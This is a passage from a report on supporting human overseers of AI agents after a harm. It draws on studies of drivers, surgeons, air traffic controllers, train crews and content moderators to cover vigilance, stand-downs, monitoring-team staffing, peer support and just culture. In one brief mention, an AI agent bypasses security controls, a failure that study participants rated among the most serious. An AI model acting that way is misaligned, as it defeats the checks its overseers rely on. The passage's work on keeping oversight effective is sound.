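The failures in these experiments were simulated or had little effect on participants, whereas an overseer may have approved something that injured a patient. Ebinger and colleagues found that people watch more closely when the stakes are higher, at least while the stakes remain high. In one drive, they added heavy rain and slight swerves, and told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove. Participants spent 27 per cent of that drive looking at the video, compared with 42 per cent of the safer drive, and took control an average of 3.3 times instead of 1.3. Everyone did the safer drive first, so the order could have affected the comparison, although people usually grow more relaxed with experience.

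Regular reminders of a system's weaknesses may keep people attentive longer than one dramatic failure does. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, ran two studies in which 45 people in total drove the same simulated commute five times. In one study, the car worked smoothly during ordinary driving, while in the other it sometimes announced that it had reached its limits and asked the driver to take over. These requests helped keep drivers watching and improved their interventions.

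An eye-tracking system warned drivers who looked away for too long, but Nkusi and colleagues still call the number of critical responses to an unannounced failure alarming. They also cite a study in which 49 people used a more automated car on five consecutive days. The drivers' trust rose with repeated use, even after an emergency handover.

None of these drivers had hurt anyone. Clinicians involved in serious harm sometimes change their decisions for a year, and just over half of the Dutch doctors and nurses described earlier recalled being constantly alert for more than a month. Severe harm and personal responsibility could therefore keep overseers watchful for much longer than a swerve in a simulator does. Whether this would help them catch more failures depends partly on why attention declines.

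*Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* sets out two competing explanations for why people get worse at monitoring over time. On the overload view, watching is demanding and uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover, so an overseer who watches more intensely after a harm would tire sooner. On the underload view, watching is so undemanding that the mind wanders, and a harm might help by making the task feel important. Poor sleep could worsen the decline in either case. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that sleep deprivation seems to aggravate it, and about half of surgeons sleep badly after an adverse event. An overseer who sleeps badly after a harm could therefore miss more during the next shift, even while feeling on edge.

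A severe failure might also lead people to delegate less to an AI system. Mittal's participants rated an agent bypassing security controls as one of the most serious failures, and it reduced their stated willingness to delegate more than other failures did. But only 5 of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it, so most were predicting how they would react.

No known study has measured how closely drivers, pilots, air traffic controllers or radiologists monitor an automated system after a real failure. *Understanding Is Key* observed railway signallers using real automation, but only during normal operations, and found that those who understood it better and had more faith in it intervened less often. In *Under pressure*, drivers faced simulated ransomware and a screen failure in an automated car, and their general trust in automation was about the same before and after.

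Repeated alarms have a more predictable effect. People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. An organisation can cause it by making its alarms more sensitive after a harm. Suppose an automatic monitor performs like the overseer in the earlier example, so that at the best threshold about 1 alarm in 20 is real. If a manager lowers the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5, the monitor catches 9 more harmful cases in every 10,000, but only about 1 alarm in 34 is real. Staff would cancel that gain by dismissing just one real alarm in ten without looking.

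Some radiologists already find an AI tool's false alarms too burdensome. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool to detect bleeding in the brain. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. These are opinions, and radiologists who distrust a warning may still recheck the scan. If they don't, the tool can't help them catch bleeding they missed.

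## Should overseers step back after a harm, and how many staff does that take?

If poor sleep or a wandering mind makes an overseer miss more cases on the shift after a harm, an obvious precaution is a stand-down, a period off oversight duty. Air traffic controllers, train crews and surgeons already have rules or guidance for stand-downs. There is much less evidence that they make later cases safer, and the closest test comes from heart surgery.

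### Operations in the 48 hours after a death

Goldstone, Callaghan and colleagues (2004), in *Should surgeons take a break after an intraoperative death?*, examined five years of records from Papworth Hospital, a heart and lung centre in England, during which 81 patients died on the operating table. The hospital's seven surgeons kept working, and operated on 233 other patients within 48 hours of losing a patient this way. The researchers compared each of these 233 patients with four controls matched for surgeon, year, type of operation and urgency.

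Overall, patients were no more likely to die in hospital if their surgeon had just lost someone else.

| Operations compared | Patients treated after a death | Died | Controls who died | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, within 48 hours of a death | 233 | 7.7% | 7.9% | 1.06 (0.60 to 1.90) |
| Within 24 hours | 132 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 0.56 (0.24 to 1.29) |
| Within 12 hours | 60 | 8.3% | 9.2% | 1.03 (0.36 to 2.99) |
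| After a death in emergency surgery | 148 | 8.8% | 7.3% | 1.34 (0.66 to 2.70) |
| After a death in planned surgery | 85 | 5.9% | 8.5% | 0.69 (0.24 to 1.95) |

This doesn't rule out a real danger. If about 8 per cent of the patients would have died anyway, the confidence interval in the top row is consistent with a true death rate of 5 to 14 per cent.

The results also don't support the idea that the first day after a death is the most dangerous. A 24-hour ban on operating would have stopped 132 of the 233 operations, and those patients did better than their controls. Subtracting them from the total leaves 101 patients operated on between 24 and 48 hours after a death. Ten of them died, compared with 21 of 404 controls, though chance could explain the difference.

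Most consultants thought an unexpected death in a routine operation was a stronger reason to stop than a death in an emergency. The figures in the table suggest the opposite, although the difference could also easily be due to chance. Goldstone and colleagues suggest that a team may be tired after a long emergency, whereas an unexpected death makes everyone more careful. If tiredness is the problem, surgeons need rest after a long emergency whether or not the patient survives.

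Among patients who survived, those treated after a death stayed in hospital 15 per cent longer than controls (confidence interval 3 to 24 per cent), which is the finding that Akyol and colleagues cite. Their odds of spending more than a day in intensive care were 64 per cent higher (8 to 152 per cent). The size of the intensive-care effect depends heavily on the method. When patients who died are included, 32 per cent of those treated after a death spent more than a day in intensive care, against 28 per cent of controls. Those percentages imply odds about 20 per cent higher, but the matched analysis gave a figure of 80 per cent.

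Goldstone and colleagues took the longer stays as a sign that surgeons may perform worse after a death, and said this supports a pause. Extra caution could also explain the longer stays.

The study covered seven surgeons at one hospital, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, and it included only operations that went ahead. A surgeon who felt too upset may have postponed the hardest cases, so the results don't show what would happen if a hospital made every surgeon continue. A randomised trial would be difficult, because patients would have to agree to an operation by a surgeon who had just lost a patient.

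### Who should decide whether to stop?

The best-known call for a 24-hour pause came from a Scottish inquiry into the deaths of two patients on the same list of planned operations. *Surgeons' attitudes to intraoperative death* (Smith and Jones, 2001) quotes the inquiry's reasoning that after such a death a surgeon is "not in the frame of mind to continue to operate that day". But of 16 Welsh orthopaedic surgeons who had had a patient die in theatre, only one had cancelled the rest of the day's operations.

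In *Facing up to surgical deaths*, an editorial on Goldstone's study, the heart surgeon de Leval (2004) argued that a fixed 24-hour rule lacks scientific credibility because it ignores the circumstances of the death and the resilience of the people involved. He wanted the whole surgical team to decide each time. He reported that the UK outside Scotland recorded 21,991 deaths around the time of surgery in one year, 11 per cent of them during the operation, so a fixed rule would have applied about 2,400 times.

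Deciding case by case has the weakness of relying on the judgment of people who have just been through the event. Goldstone and colleagues also surveyed 371 British heart surgeons and anaesthetists. Only 29 per cent thought a death in theatre impaired their later work, and about a quarter thought they should stop after one, though just over half wanted guidelines.

Readiness to work is also a poor guide to how somebody will work. *Death on the table*, a review of interviews with operating theatre staff, describes South African trainee anaesthetists who were willing to resume work at once. One of them then "double-checked, triple-checked" the equipment and watched the surgeon "like a hawk" for several days.

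Other staff keep working when they don't want to. Mathias (2021) reports a US survey in which 82 operating theatre staff had experienced a death during surgery. More than 60 per cent had kept working within 24 hours and wanted to, but 24 per cent had kept working without wanting to. Of those who hadn't wanted to, 13 per cent (two or three people) felt that their abilities had suffered.

Pausing overseers briefly by default after a harm avoids relying on their self-assessment, and means a junior engineer doesn't have to ask for a pause. Someone who had no part in the harm can then decide when the overseer returns.

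### Rules in aviation, railways and surgery

Air traffic control comes closest to such a default. SKYbrary's *Post-incident withdrawal of air traffic controllers from control positions* (2022) summarises the practice of 13 air traffic service providers. US railways instead offer relief, under a rule set out in the Federal Register's *Critical Incident Stress Plans* (2014). The Royal College of Surgeons of England gives British surgeons guidance in *Supporting surgeons after adverse events*.

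| Worker | Event | Usual response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | A serious incident, by varying definitions | Off the control position for up to three days during a first investigation | Automatic in nearly all cases, often with a supervisor's judgment; controllers can also withdraw themselves |
| US train crew or dispatcher | A death, a lost limb or a similarly serious injury, or a catastrophic accident that could impair safe work | An offer of relief for the rest of that duty period, and more leave if necessary | The employee, who may accept or decline |
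| British surgeon | An unexpected death or serious injury, or another event that causes the surgeon significant distress | Changed duties for two weeks, with no operating for at least one | The hospital's medical director |

A few days off the control position give investigators time to check whether the controller made a mistake. The surgeon's two weeks are partly for recovery and partly for the medical director to find out whether a formal investigation is necessary. Neither SKYbrary nor RCS England compares the later safety of people who stepped back with that of people who didn't.

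There is more information from railways about health, but little about safety. According to the Federal Register, the US regulator expected its rule to cost about $1.9 million over 20 years and bring $2.6 million in benefits, mostly because fewer employees would leave or need long-term care. The regulator found no studies of how well treatment works among US rail workers, and the railways' trade association called the healthcare savings speculative.

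Many drivers take far more time off than the rest of a shift. Rail Suicide Prevention, a British rail-industry website, gives an average of 44.9 days lost per driver after a fatality. *Health Effects of Person-Under-Train Incidents on Train Drivers* (2025), a systematic review, includes one study in which drivers were absent for an average of 14 days after a suicide or attempted suicide, but 14 per cent were absent for more than six months. Drivers with more severe symptoms were absent for longer, so it is hard to tell whether time off helps. Other drivers seem to need little time off. *Professional and Medical Outcomes for French Train Drivers* reports that 4 per cent of 202 drivers had post-traumatic stress when assessed just after an accident.

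The US railway rule can also help decide which AI overseers a stand-down should cover. It covers a dispatcher who mistakenly authorises a train movement that causes a collision, even if the dispatcher is far from the tracks. An engineer who approves a harmful command is in much the same position. But the rule leaves out people who see an accident only on live video, so an equivalent rule for AI would exclude a moderator who watches a livestreamed killing and can do nothing about it.

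The rule doesn't cover near misses either, because the regulator judged that the science did not support including them and that railways would struggle to know when one had occurred. There is some reason to include them in a rule for overseers, since many of the Dutch doctors described earlier recalled long-lasting hypervigilance even after incidents that hurt nobody.

Overseers of AI systems may not learn of a harm until weeks after it happens. A train driver knows at once that the train has hit someone, but OpenAI's security team may have taken up to eight weeks to document the Medicare breach. A stand-down should therefore begin when the overseer learns of the harm, because one that began on the date of the harm could be over by then.

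### A pause, a new job or regular rotation

A pause from duty can outlast an overseer's reaction to a harm only if the reaction is short. The obstetricians in Singh's study stopped switching delivery methods once more than 72 hours separated two births, and 72 hours is about the longest that controllers usually stay off duty. But after a patient's major bleed, doctors prescribed less warfarin for at least a year, and no employer will keep someone off duty for that long. A few days or weeks off may be enough for the worst of the shock and lost sleep to pass, but the overseer may still return with a changed threshold.

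Time away could even preserve an overseer's suspicion. While off duty, they don't see the harmless cases that should gradually offset the caution justified by one harm, so they may come back just as suspicious unless colleagues show them what happened in the meantime.

Moving somebody permanently to other work is a much bigger step. In the train-driver study with the longest absences, 57 per cent of those who were away for more than six months moved to indoor jobs and the other 43 per cent retired early. Some people need such a change, and an employer may have to insist on it if an investigation finds that an overseer lacks the skill for the job, though a single harm is weak evidence of that. RCS England advises hospitals to exclude surgeons from work only in exceptional circumstances, to find them other duties and to keep them in touch with colleagues.

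Rotation applies to everyone on a schedule, whether or not there has been a harm, so it carries no suggestion of blame. It is mainly a way to limit fatigue and distressing exposure. OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia from the European Union's workplace-safety agency, recommends several measures for content moderators:

- limits on the hours they spend on the most disturbing material
- alternation between disturbing and neutral tasks
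- frequent compulsory breaks away from screens
- temporary moves to lower-risk queues
- permission to skip an item without penalty
- recovery leave after long exposure or a critical incident

Nobody seems to have tested these recommendations in a trial with moderators. The surveys described earlier gave conflicting results on whether longer exposure goes with worse health, and none compared moderators who had a limit with similar moderators who had none. Limits can also fail in practice. OSHwiki warns that workers may bypass safeguards to earn more or finish sooner, and that EU workplace-safety law generally does not protect self-employed moderators.

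The evidence for breaks is better, though it concerns attention. Half-hour breaks helped participants in Mackworth's experiments, but they were watching a clock in a laboratory, so the best interval for someone reading an agent's logs could be quite different.

Rotation also exposes more people. If ten moderators share the material that five used to see, each sees half as much. Rotation reduces the total damage if repeated exposure makes people more sensitive, and may increase it if people get used to the material.

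Research on train drivers doesn't settle whether people more often get used to repeated accidents or become more sensitive to them. The 2025 review counts two studies that found drivers getting used to fatal accidents and four that found them becoming more sensitive. In one of the two studies, drivers with one or two accidents averaged 20.7 on a scale of trauma symptoms, and those with six or more averaged 14.2. But drivers who coped badly may have left the job before their sixth accident. In one of the four, subway drivers with at least two accidents had 3.6 times the odds of ever having had PTSD, compared with drivers who had none. Their odds would be higher even if they hadn't become more sensitive, because each accident is another chance to develop PTSD.

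### What a stand-down costs

If an overseer steps back, someone else has to do the work and may be less skilled at it. In the signal-detection example, an overseer with a d′ of 2 who becomes too cautious by half a unit adds 18 per cent to the total loss from errors. A stand-in with a d′ of 1.5 adds 43 per cent, even at the best threshold for that level of skill. Replacing the experienced overseer would therefore make decisions worse, unless the harm had reduced their sensitivity as well as shifting their threshold. They may still need time off for their own sake, but the organisation shouldn't assume that the public is safer while they are away.

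Each time an engineer stands down, they also have to hand over their work. They may know why an agent has permission to use a certain database, or which warning a colleague dismissed last week, and some of that won't be in the notes. The US railway rule covers the most urgent part of the handover. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Content of a critical incident stress plan*, a railway must offer relief once the employee has done whatever is necessary for people's safety and has documented the incident. For an engineer, that would mean stopping the agent and writing down what they saw before going home.

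Sending the engineer home does not fix a faulty model, which will produce the same kind of command for whoever takes over. It may also remove the person who knows most about the failure. Changing the engineer's duties can be better, because the engineer can then help investigators without approving anything.

Finally, removal can feel like punishment. Most of the organisations in SKYbrary's survey aim to bring controllers back, and their stated reasons for withdrawing them include protecting their welfare and avoiding any implication of blame. RCS England tells managers to describe the recovery period as a "neutral act". People are more likely to believe this if everyone closely involved steps back under an existing rule. If a manager removes only one of four engineers, colleagues will probably think that engineer was at fault.

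### How many people does a team need?

Suppose a company wants two people watching its AI agents at all times. That takes 2 × 168 = 336 hours of live monitoring a week. Every other input in this example is an assumption, chosen to show how the calculation works.

| What the team has to allow for | Assumption | People needed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays, sickness and other absence | Each person is available for 28.8 hours a week, which is a 36-hour contract less a fifth | 11.7 |
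| Work away from the live screen | Live monitoring takes up 60% of available time | 19.4 |
| Vacant posts | 30% of staff leave each year, and replacing each one takes three months | 21.0 |
| Stand-downs | Six harms a year each stand three people down for two weeks | 21.7 |

The first figure is 336 / 28.8, or about 11.7 people. If people spend 60 per cent of their working time on live monitoring, each supplies 17.28 hours a week, and the company needs 336 / 17.28, or about 19.4 people. If 30 per cent of posts become vacant each year and stay vacant for a quarter of a year, 7.5 per cent are empty on average. Dividing by 0.925 to allow for this raises the total to about 21.0. The stand-downs take 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 person-weeks a year, or about 0.7 of a person. That brings the total to about 21.7, so the team needs 22 people.

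Time away from the screen adds the most staff, nearly eight people, which is more than ten times as many as the stand-downs add. This time covers breaks, handovers, training and the review of past cases. If a company doesn't budget for it, monitors can do these things only by leaving the screens unwatched.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Changed assumption | People needed | Team size |
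|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 22 |
| Live monitoring takes up 80% of available time | 16.5 | 17 |
| Live monitoring takes up 50% of available time | 25.9 | 26 |
| 15% of staff leave each year | 20.9 | 21 |
| Each stand-down lasts four weeks | 22.4 | 23 |
| Each stand-down lasts 45 calendar days | 23.2 | 24 |

If a company had monitors alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of other work, they would spend at most 50 per cent of their time watching, and the company would need at least 26 people. The attrition rate is particularly uncertain, since no sound estimate exists even for content moderators, but halving the assumed rate reduces the number of staff needed by only one.

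The main difficulty with stand-downs is that several people are absent at once, which the average of 0.7 people absent does not show. If no two stand-downs overlap, three people are absent for 12 weeks of the year and nobody is absent for the other 40. A team of 22 usually has about 20 people in post because of vacancies. When three of them stand down, the other 17 have to spend 69 per cent of their available time on live monitoring instead of 58 per cent, or about three more hours a week each. They can manage that for a fortnight, but they will lose breaks and training just after a harm, when some of them may also be sleeping badly.

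A small team may not be able to cover its hours if members stand down. Under the same assumptions, keeping one monitor on duty throughout a 40-hour working week requires a team of four. If three of them stand down, the remaining person can cover fewer than 29 of the 40 hours, even with no other duties.

Short staffing can also weaken the stand-down rule. In *Controllers being returned to work after an incident*, a confidential report that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published in 2013, someone complained that a controller had moved to another area after two aircraft came too close, before any investigation had begun. The person feared that managers would skip the stand-down procedure more often as the number of controllers fell. Airservices Australia, which employs the controllers, replied that a manager may let a controller keep working with precautions such as a lighter workload,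 simpler tasks or closer supervision, but must record the decision.

A small oversight team could use the same precautions, or train people elsewhere in the company to fill in. It could also reduce its workload. At small air traffic control units, a controller may have to stay in position until relief arrives, but one organisation in SKYbrary's survey always withdraws the controller, and restricts or suspends traffic if nobody else is available. An AI company could run fewer agents until its overseers return, as long as someone on duty has the authority to switch the others off.

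## Does support after a harm help people and their work?

An overseer who stands down after a harm gets some rest, but may spend the time alone, thinking about what happened. Many hospitals therefore offer clinicians a conversation with a trained colleague, and an AI company could do the same for its overseers. Clinicians say they want this kind of support, which is a good reason to offer it. But there is little evidence that it speeds recovery, and apparently none that it improves later decisions.

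### How hospital peer support works

Many programmes follow a model that Susan Scott and colleagues developed at the University of Missouri, whose forYOU team started in 2009. PSNet describes its three tiers:

1. Colleagues and managers with basic training notice that someone has been involved in an adverse event, and check on them.
2. A trained peer supporter talks to the person one to one, looks out for signs of distress, and can bring in patient-safety or risk-management staff.
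3. A professional counsellor sees anyone who needs more help than a colleague can give.

The Missouri team expected the first tier to be enough for about 60 per cent of people, the second for 30 per cent and the third for 10 per cent. A Spanish hospital that adopted the model got very different figures. In *Second Victim Support at the Core of Severe Adverse Event Investigation*, Cobos-Vargas, Pérez-Pérez and colleagues (2022) report that trained staff there interviewed all 135 workers involved in 23 serious events and judged 47 to be second victims. Help from immediate colleagues was enough for 7 (15 per cent), while 33 needed a trained supporter (70 per cent) and 7 needed a specialist (15 per cent).

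Much of the difference may arise because the Spanish percentages cover only the 47 distressed workers, while PSNet applies the 60 per cent to all clinicians involved. Of all 135 Spanish workers, 70 per cent needed no more than the first tier, 24 per cent needed the second and 5 per cent the third. An AI company could therefore plan for roughly 5 to 10 in every 100 people involved in a harm to need professional help.

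Programmes also differ in how support begins. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, RISE (Resilience in Stressful Events) has peer responders on call day and night, but somebody has to call them. *Emotional Responses and Support Needs of Healthcare Professionals* (Schrøder and Assing Hvidt, 2023) describes Denmark's Buddy Study, in which midwives and doctors each choose two "buddies" in advance. After an event, the person involved, a colleague or a manager can call on a buddy, and the hospital pays the buddy for two hours.

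Support programmes that wait for people to call can miss some who need help. Trained peers at a Texas medical centre had 33 support conversations in three months, some about personal problems or bullying (High and Forest, 2025, *Peer Support Targeting the Second Victim Phenomenon*). The Spanish hospital interviewed everyone, including 11 distressed workers who had been unable to talk to anyone about the event. An oversight team should probably arrange a conversation by default and let the overseer decline it.

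Supporting colleagues can be tiring too. *Promoting the Psychological Well-Being of Healthcare Providers* cites a survey in which over 90 per cent of RISE responders found the role meaningful, but 28 per cent reported feeling burnt out by it.

### Does talking to a colleague speed recovery?

*Avoiding 'second victims' in healthcare* (Simms-Ellis, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 studies of support for clinicians after safety incidents. Only 11 tested whether the support worked, and one of those was a randomised trial. That trial, *Healing Our Own* (2020), assigned staff involved in a bad outcome in childbirth to either routine support or follow-up with a trained peer. Six months later, both groups had recovered equally well. It was a pilot study, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and it had no group that went without support.

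The other seven studies of peer support gave mixed results. In one, after a programme began, fewer staff intended to leave, but the paper's text and table give different p-values, only one of which is statistically significant. In another, nurses who had used RISE reported more resilience but also more burnout than those who hadn't. Nurses who were more burnt out may have been more likely to ask for help, which could explain the higher burnout.

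Before-and-after comparisons are especially unreliable here because most clinicians recover within weeks or months anyway, so a programme that did nothing could look successful. *Strengthening the Culture of Well-Being in Rural Hospitals Through RISE Peer Support* (Malik, Yenokyan and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of staff at two US hospital systems before and after RISE began. After two years, anxiety was about 1 point lower on a 21-point scale, and burnout was also lower. But only one system had a two-year survey, and neither had a comparison group. The first survey was in August 2022, so staff could have improved because the pandemic was fading. Several of the researchers work at Johns Hopkins, where RISE originated.

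*Testing an Intervention to Improve Health Care Worker Well-Being*, a much larger randomised trial, tested a different peer programme, Stress First Aid, during the pandemic. It covered 2,077 workers at 28 hospitals and health centres and found no overall effect. Workers aged 30 or under at the health centres had less distress and post-traumatic stress, but the researchers looked for that pattern only afterwards. The trial concerned the general strain of the pandemic, so it is only indirect evidence about people who have just been involved in a harm.

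Structured programmes for people who are already distressed may help more. *The impact of a PERMA model-based multi-component positive psychology group intervention* compared 42 nurses who took part in a group programme with 41 who did not. All were second victims, and the two groups had similar anxiety scores at the start. Three months after the programme, the average anxiety score was 8.2 for those who had taken part and 11.0 for the others. The nurses rated their own anxiety and presumably knew whether they had received the programme, which could have exaggerated the difference.

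None of the 11 studies that Simms-Ellis and colleagues assessed recorded clinicians' later decisions or errors. They measured outcomes such as distress, confidence and intention to leave, which could improve without better judgment. For example, an engineer could feel much better after talking to a colleague and still block every database command. A more recent review, *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, also found little evidence on staff retention or patient safety. One study calculated that RISE could save a hospital $1.81 million a year through lower turnover and absence, but that figure comes from a model.

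In 27 of the studies in the Simms-Ellis review, staff particularly wanted practical support and guidance, such as advice on the investigation or on talking to the patient's family, but this was not among the five kinds of support they most often received. After a harm, an engineer may want to know who will read the approval log, what the investigators will ask, and who is telling the patients. A manager can answer those questions without training in counselling.

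### Why debriefing is no longer recommended

Psychological debriefing is a session held soon after a traumatic event. People go over what happened and how they felt, and are told that their reactions are normal. The best-known version is critical incident stress debriefing. *Evaluation of the Implementation of the NFFF Stress First Aid Intervention* describes how it spread through the US fire service from the 1980s. By the mid-1990s, most fire and ambulance organisations had a debriefing team, and many expected ambitious staff to take part.

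Trials then failed to find the expected benefit. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 15 randomised trials of single-session debriefing. The sessions did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. In one trial, people who were debriefed had 2.5 times the control group's odds of PTSD a year later (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.24 to 5.09). One trial is weak evidence of harm, but the lack of benefit was consistent enough for the reviewers to recommend an end to compulsory debriefing.

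*Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002) combined seven studies and measured how much people's symptoms improved. The improvement was 0.47 standard deviations with no intervention and 0.13 with critical incident stress debriefing. These results give no reason to think debriefing helped, but they also don't show that it slowed recovery, because the confidence intervals overlap.

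Supporters of debriefing can reply that many of these trials tested individual sessions with trauma victims, whereas debriefing was designed for groups of emergency workers. The evidence from such groups is a little more favourable. *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals* describes two randomised trials in which debriefing had small benefits for soldiers. But *Peer Support and Crisis-Focused Psychological Interventions Designed to Mitigate Post-Traumatic Stress Injuries* summarises a trial of emergency workers in which group debriefing did no better against post-traumatic stress than stress education or screening alone. Colleagues who want to meet and talk after a harm have little reason to avoid doing so, but a manager shouldn't make anyone attend.

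NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, has advised since 2018 against offering psychologically focused debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD. It recommends the following instead:

- For people with mild symptoms in the first month, clinicians should consider monitoring them and arrange a follow-up within a month.
- For adults with clinically important symptoms, clinicians should offer individual trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, typically 8 to 12 sessions.
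- Clinicians should not give drugs, including benzodiazepines, to prevent PTSD.

NICE counts "work-related exposure to trauma, including remote exposure" among the events that can lead to PTSD, so its advice can apply to a moderator who has only seen violence on a screen. Its warning about debriefing doesn't apply to a technical review of what went wrong. An oversight team still needs that review, but the leader shouldn't turn it into group therapy.

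### A resilience programme for moderators

TaskUs, a US outsourcing company, gives its content moderators a resilience programme during paid working hours. The sessions cover topics such as music, teamwork and calming the nervous system. Between 80 and 90 per cent of moderators attend. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed 311 of the moderators. Its six authors all work for TaskUs, which designed the programme and benefits if clients believe the work is safe.

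The surveys ran for 18 months, but the moderators who completed all three took about 11 months on average. The table shows their average scores.

| Measure (range of scores) | First survey | Third survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10 to 50) | 20.2 | 21.2 | No clear change |
| Burnout (10 to 50) | 16.9 | 18.0 | Slightly worse |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10 to 50) | 45.2 | 43.6 | Slightly worse |
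| Resilience (0 to 40) | 35.7 | 34.9 | Slightly worse |

The study had no control group, so the programme may have prevented a larger decline or had no effect. The researchers argue that withholding the programme from some moderators would be unethical, but they could still learn more by introducing a new version at different times in different offices. *Thriving together supporting resilience in the healthcare workforce*, a registered trial with 1,362 participants, uses this approach to compare an early and a later launch of RISE.

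Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the third survey. The published averages imply that burnout among the other 180 rose from about 18.0 to 19.4 between the first two surveys, compared with a rise from 16.9 to 17.7 among the 131. Some of the 180 may have joined too late for a third survey, but the final results still leave out a group that was doing worse.

The finding that perceived stress did not change is even less certain. The average rose from 12.0 in the first survey to 15.1 in the third, moving from the scale's low range to its moderate range. But TaskUs added the stress questions partway through, so nobody answered them in both the first and third surveys.

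According to the paper, the study's design doesn't allow definitive causal conclusions, but TaskUs describes the study on its website as "proving that evidence-based intervention programs effectively mitigate" the effects of the work.

### What might help red-teamers?

There is even less evidence on support for red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues propose measures borrowed from four other professions but do not test them. Researchers have studied some of these measures in other workers, as the last column shows.

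| Borrowed from | Proposed measure | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | A routine for leaving the role after each session, such as switching to a different user account | No test with red-teamers |
| Therapists | A varied mix of assignments, and reminders of the work's purpose | No test with red-teamers |
| Conflict photographers | A personal list of warning signs, such as drinking more or sleeping badly, that tells a tester when to cut back | No test with red-teamers |
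| Content moderators | Smaller images and muted sound | Experiments in which blurring or filters made disturbing images less upsetting |
| Content moderators | Regular reminders of the creative, harmless things people make with AI | A discouraging experiment with pleasant images |
| Content moderators | Paid peer supporters and independent, confidential counselling | Surveys of moderators |

In an experiment that the TaskUs paper cites, moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. Those with more than two years' experience reported more stress afterwards. The experiment didn't involve red-teamers, but it shows that a measure that sounds harmless can backfire.

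The survey evidence on counselling is also hard to interpret. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or if their employers provided mental health services. Those who used the services were not significantly less distressed than others. People tend to seek counselling when they feel bad, so this doesn't show that counselling fails.

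A company with a regular red team could test some of these measures cheaply. For example, it could ask testers to use the actors' routine in randomly chosen weeks, then compare how well they slept and how many serious faults they found in weeks with and without it.

### What a just culture protects and what it punishes

Few people will confide in an employer that may be about to dismiss them. A "just culture" is meant to reduce this fear of dismissal. Under the European Union's 2014 rules on reporting aviation incidents, organisations with a just culture don't punish front-line staff for decisions that fit their training and experience, but they don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

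David Marx, who helped to bring the idea into US health care, distinguishes three kinds of behaviour, each with its own response. For an engineer who approves a harmful command, they might look like this:

- **Human error:** The engineer misreads the name of a database. The manager consoles the engineer and makes the names easier to tell apart.
- **At-risk behaviour:** The engineer skips the backup check because the queue is long and everyone else skips it. The manager coaches the engineer and shortens the queue.
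- **Reckless behaviour:** The engineer knows the command will destroy the only copy of the records and approves it to finish early. The manager may discipline the engineer.

The response depends on what the person did, regardless of the damage. Someone whose honest slip leads to a death should get support, while someone who gives a reckless approval can be disciplined even if it does no damage. This is hard to apply because people judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly.

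Reviewers often use a substitution test, in which they ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in the same circumstances. If the whole team skips the backup check, an engineer who skipped it passes the test, but reviewers should also ask why the manager allowed the practice.

Critics worry that a just culture lets negligent people escape punishment. This is a real risk because a manager has to judge whether an engineer's behaviour was at-risk or reckless, and the manager may like the engineer or want to avoid attention. An organisation can reduce the risk by having someone outside the team decide. A just culture limits only how an employer punishes its staff, so injured people can still demand an explanation and claim compensation.

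There is little evidence on the effects of a just culture. In a survey of more than 300 children's nurses cited in *Getting by "With a Little Help From My Friends"*, nurses whose employers didn't punish errors were less distressed. But distress may also lead nurses to see their employer as more punitive, so the survey can't show what caused the difference. At the Spanish hospital, incident reports rose by over 31 per cent after the support programme began. Cobos-Vargas and colleagues attribute this to a better safety culture, though there may also have been more incidents to report during the pandemic.

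### Why people don't use support

Legal risk makes people careful about what they say. PSNet describes clinicians who worry about losing their licence or being sued, and who don't know what they may discuss or with whom. Jurisdictions differ on whether a court can demand an account of a peer-support conversation, so employers should find out which rule applies before a harm occurs and tell staff. A supporter can also talk with an engineer about sleep, guilt and returning to work without discussing the technical facts.

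The Spanish hospital kept no records of its interviews, which protected workers but prevented a proper evaluation. The same team supported workers and investigated the event, which helped it reach everyone. At an AI company, however, an engineer who fears dismissal may not speak freely to someone who is also writing the incident report, so the company would do better to separate the two jobs.

People may also refuse help because they don't trust it or don't want to admit they need it. Four of the seven Spanish workers who needed a specialist declined, and the peer team followed up by telephone instead. Pendse and colleagues report that some moderators feared counsellors would tell their employer what they said, while others feared traumatising the counsellor. Liukka, Steven and colleagues (2020) note in *Action after Adverse Events in Healthcare* that blame, gossip or silence from colleagues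 can destroy informal support.

Confidentiality agreements are another barrier to support for moderators and red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues note that an agreement covering a model's weaknesses may not cover how a tester feels about finding them. Most testers can't be sure of that, so the agreement should explicitly allow them to talk about their health with a doctor, a counsellor or a peer supporter.

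Outsourcing can leave people with nobody to pay for their care. Pendse and colleagues mention a contract moderator who had to ask the company's full-time employees for money to see a psychiatrist. An AI company that hires reviewers through a contractor could require the contractor to fund their treatment. This could include treatment for some time after a reviewer leaves, since former moderators may be at least as distressed as current ones. If a harm leads to a lawsuit, treatment shouldn't wait for the verdict. NICE tells clinicians not to delay or withhold PTSD treatment solely because of court proceedings or a compensation claim.

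### What the law requires

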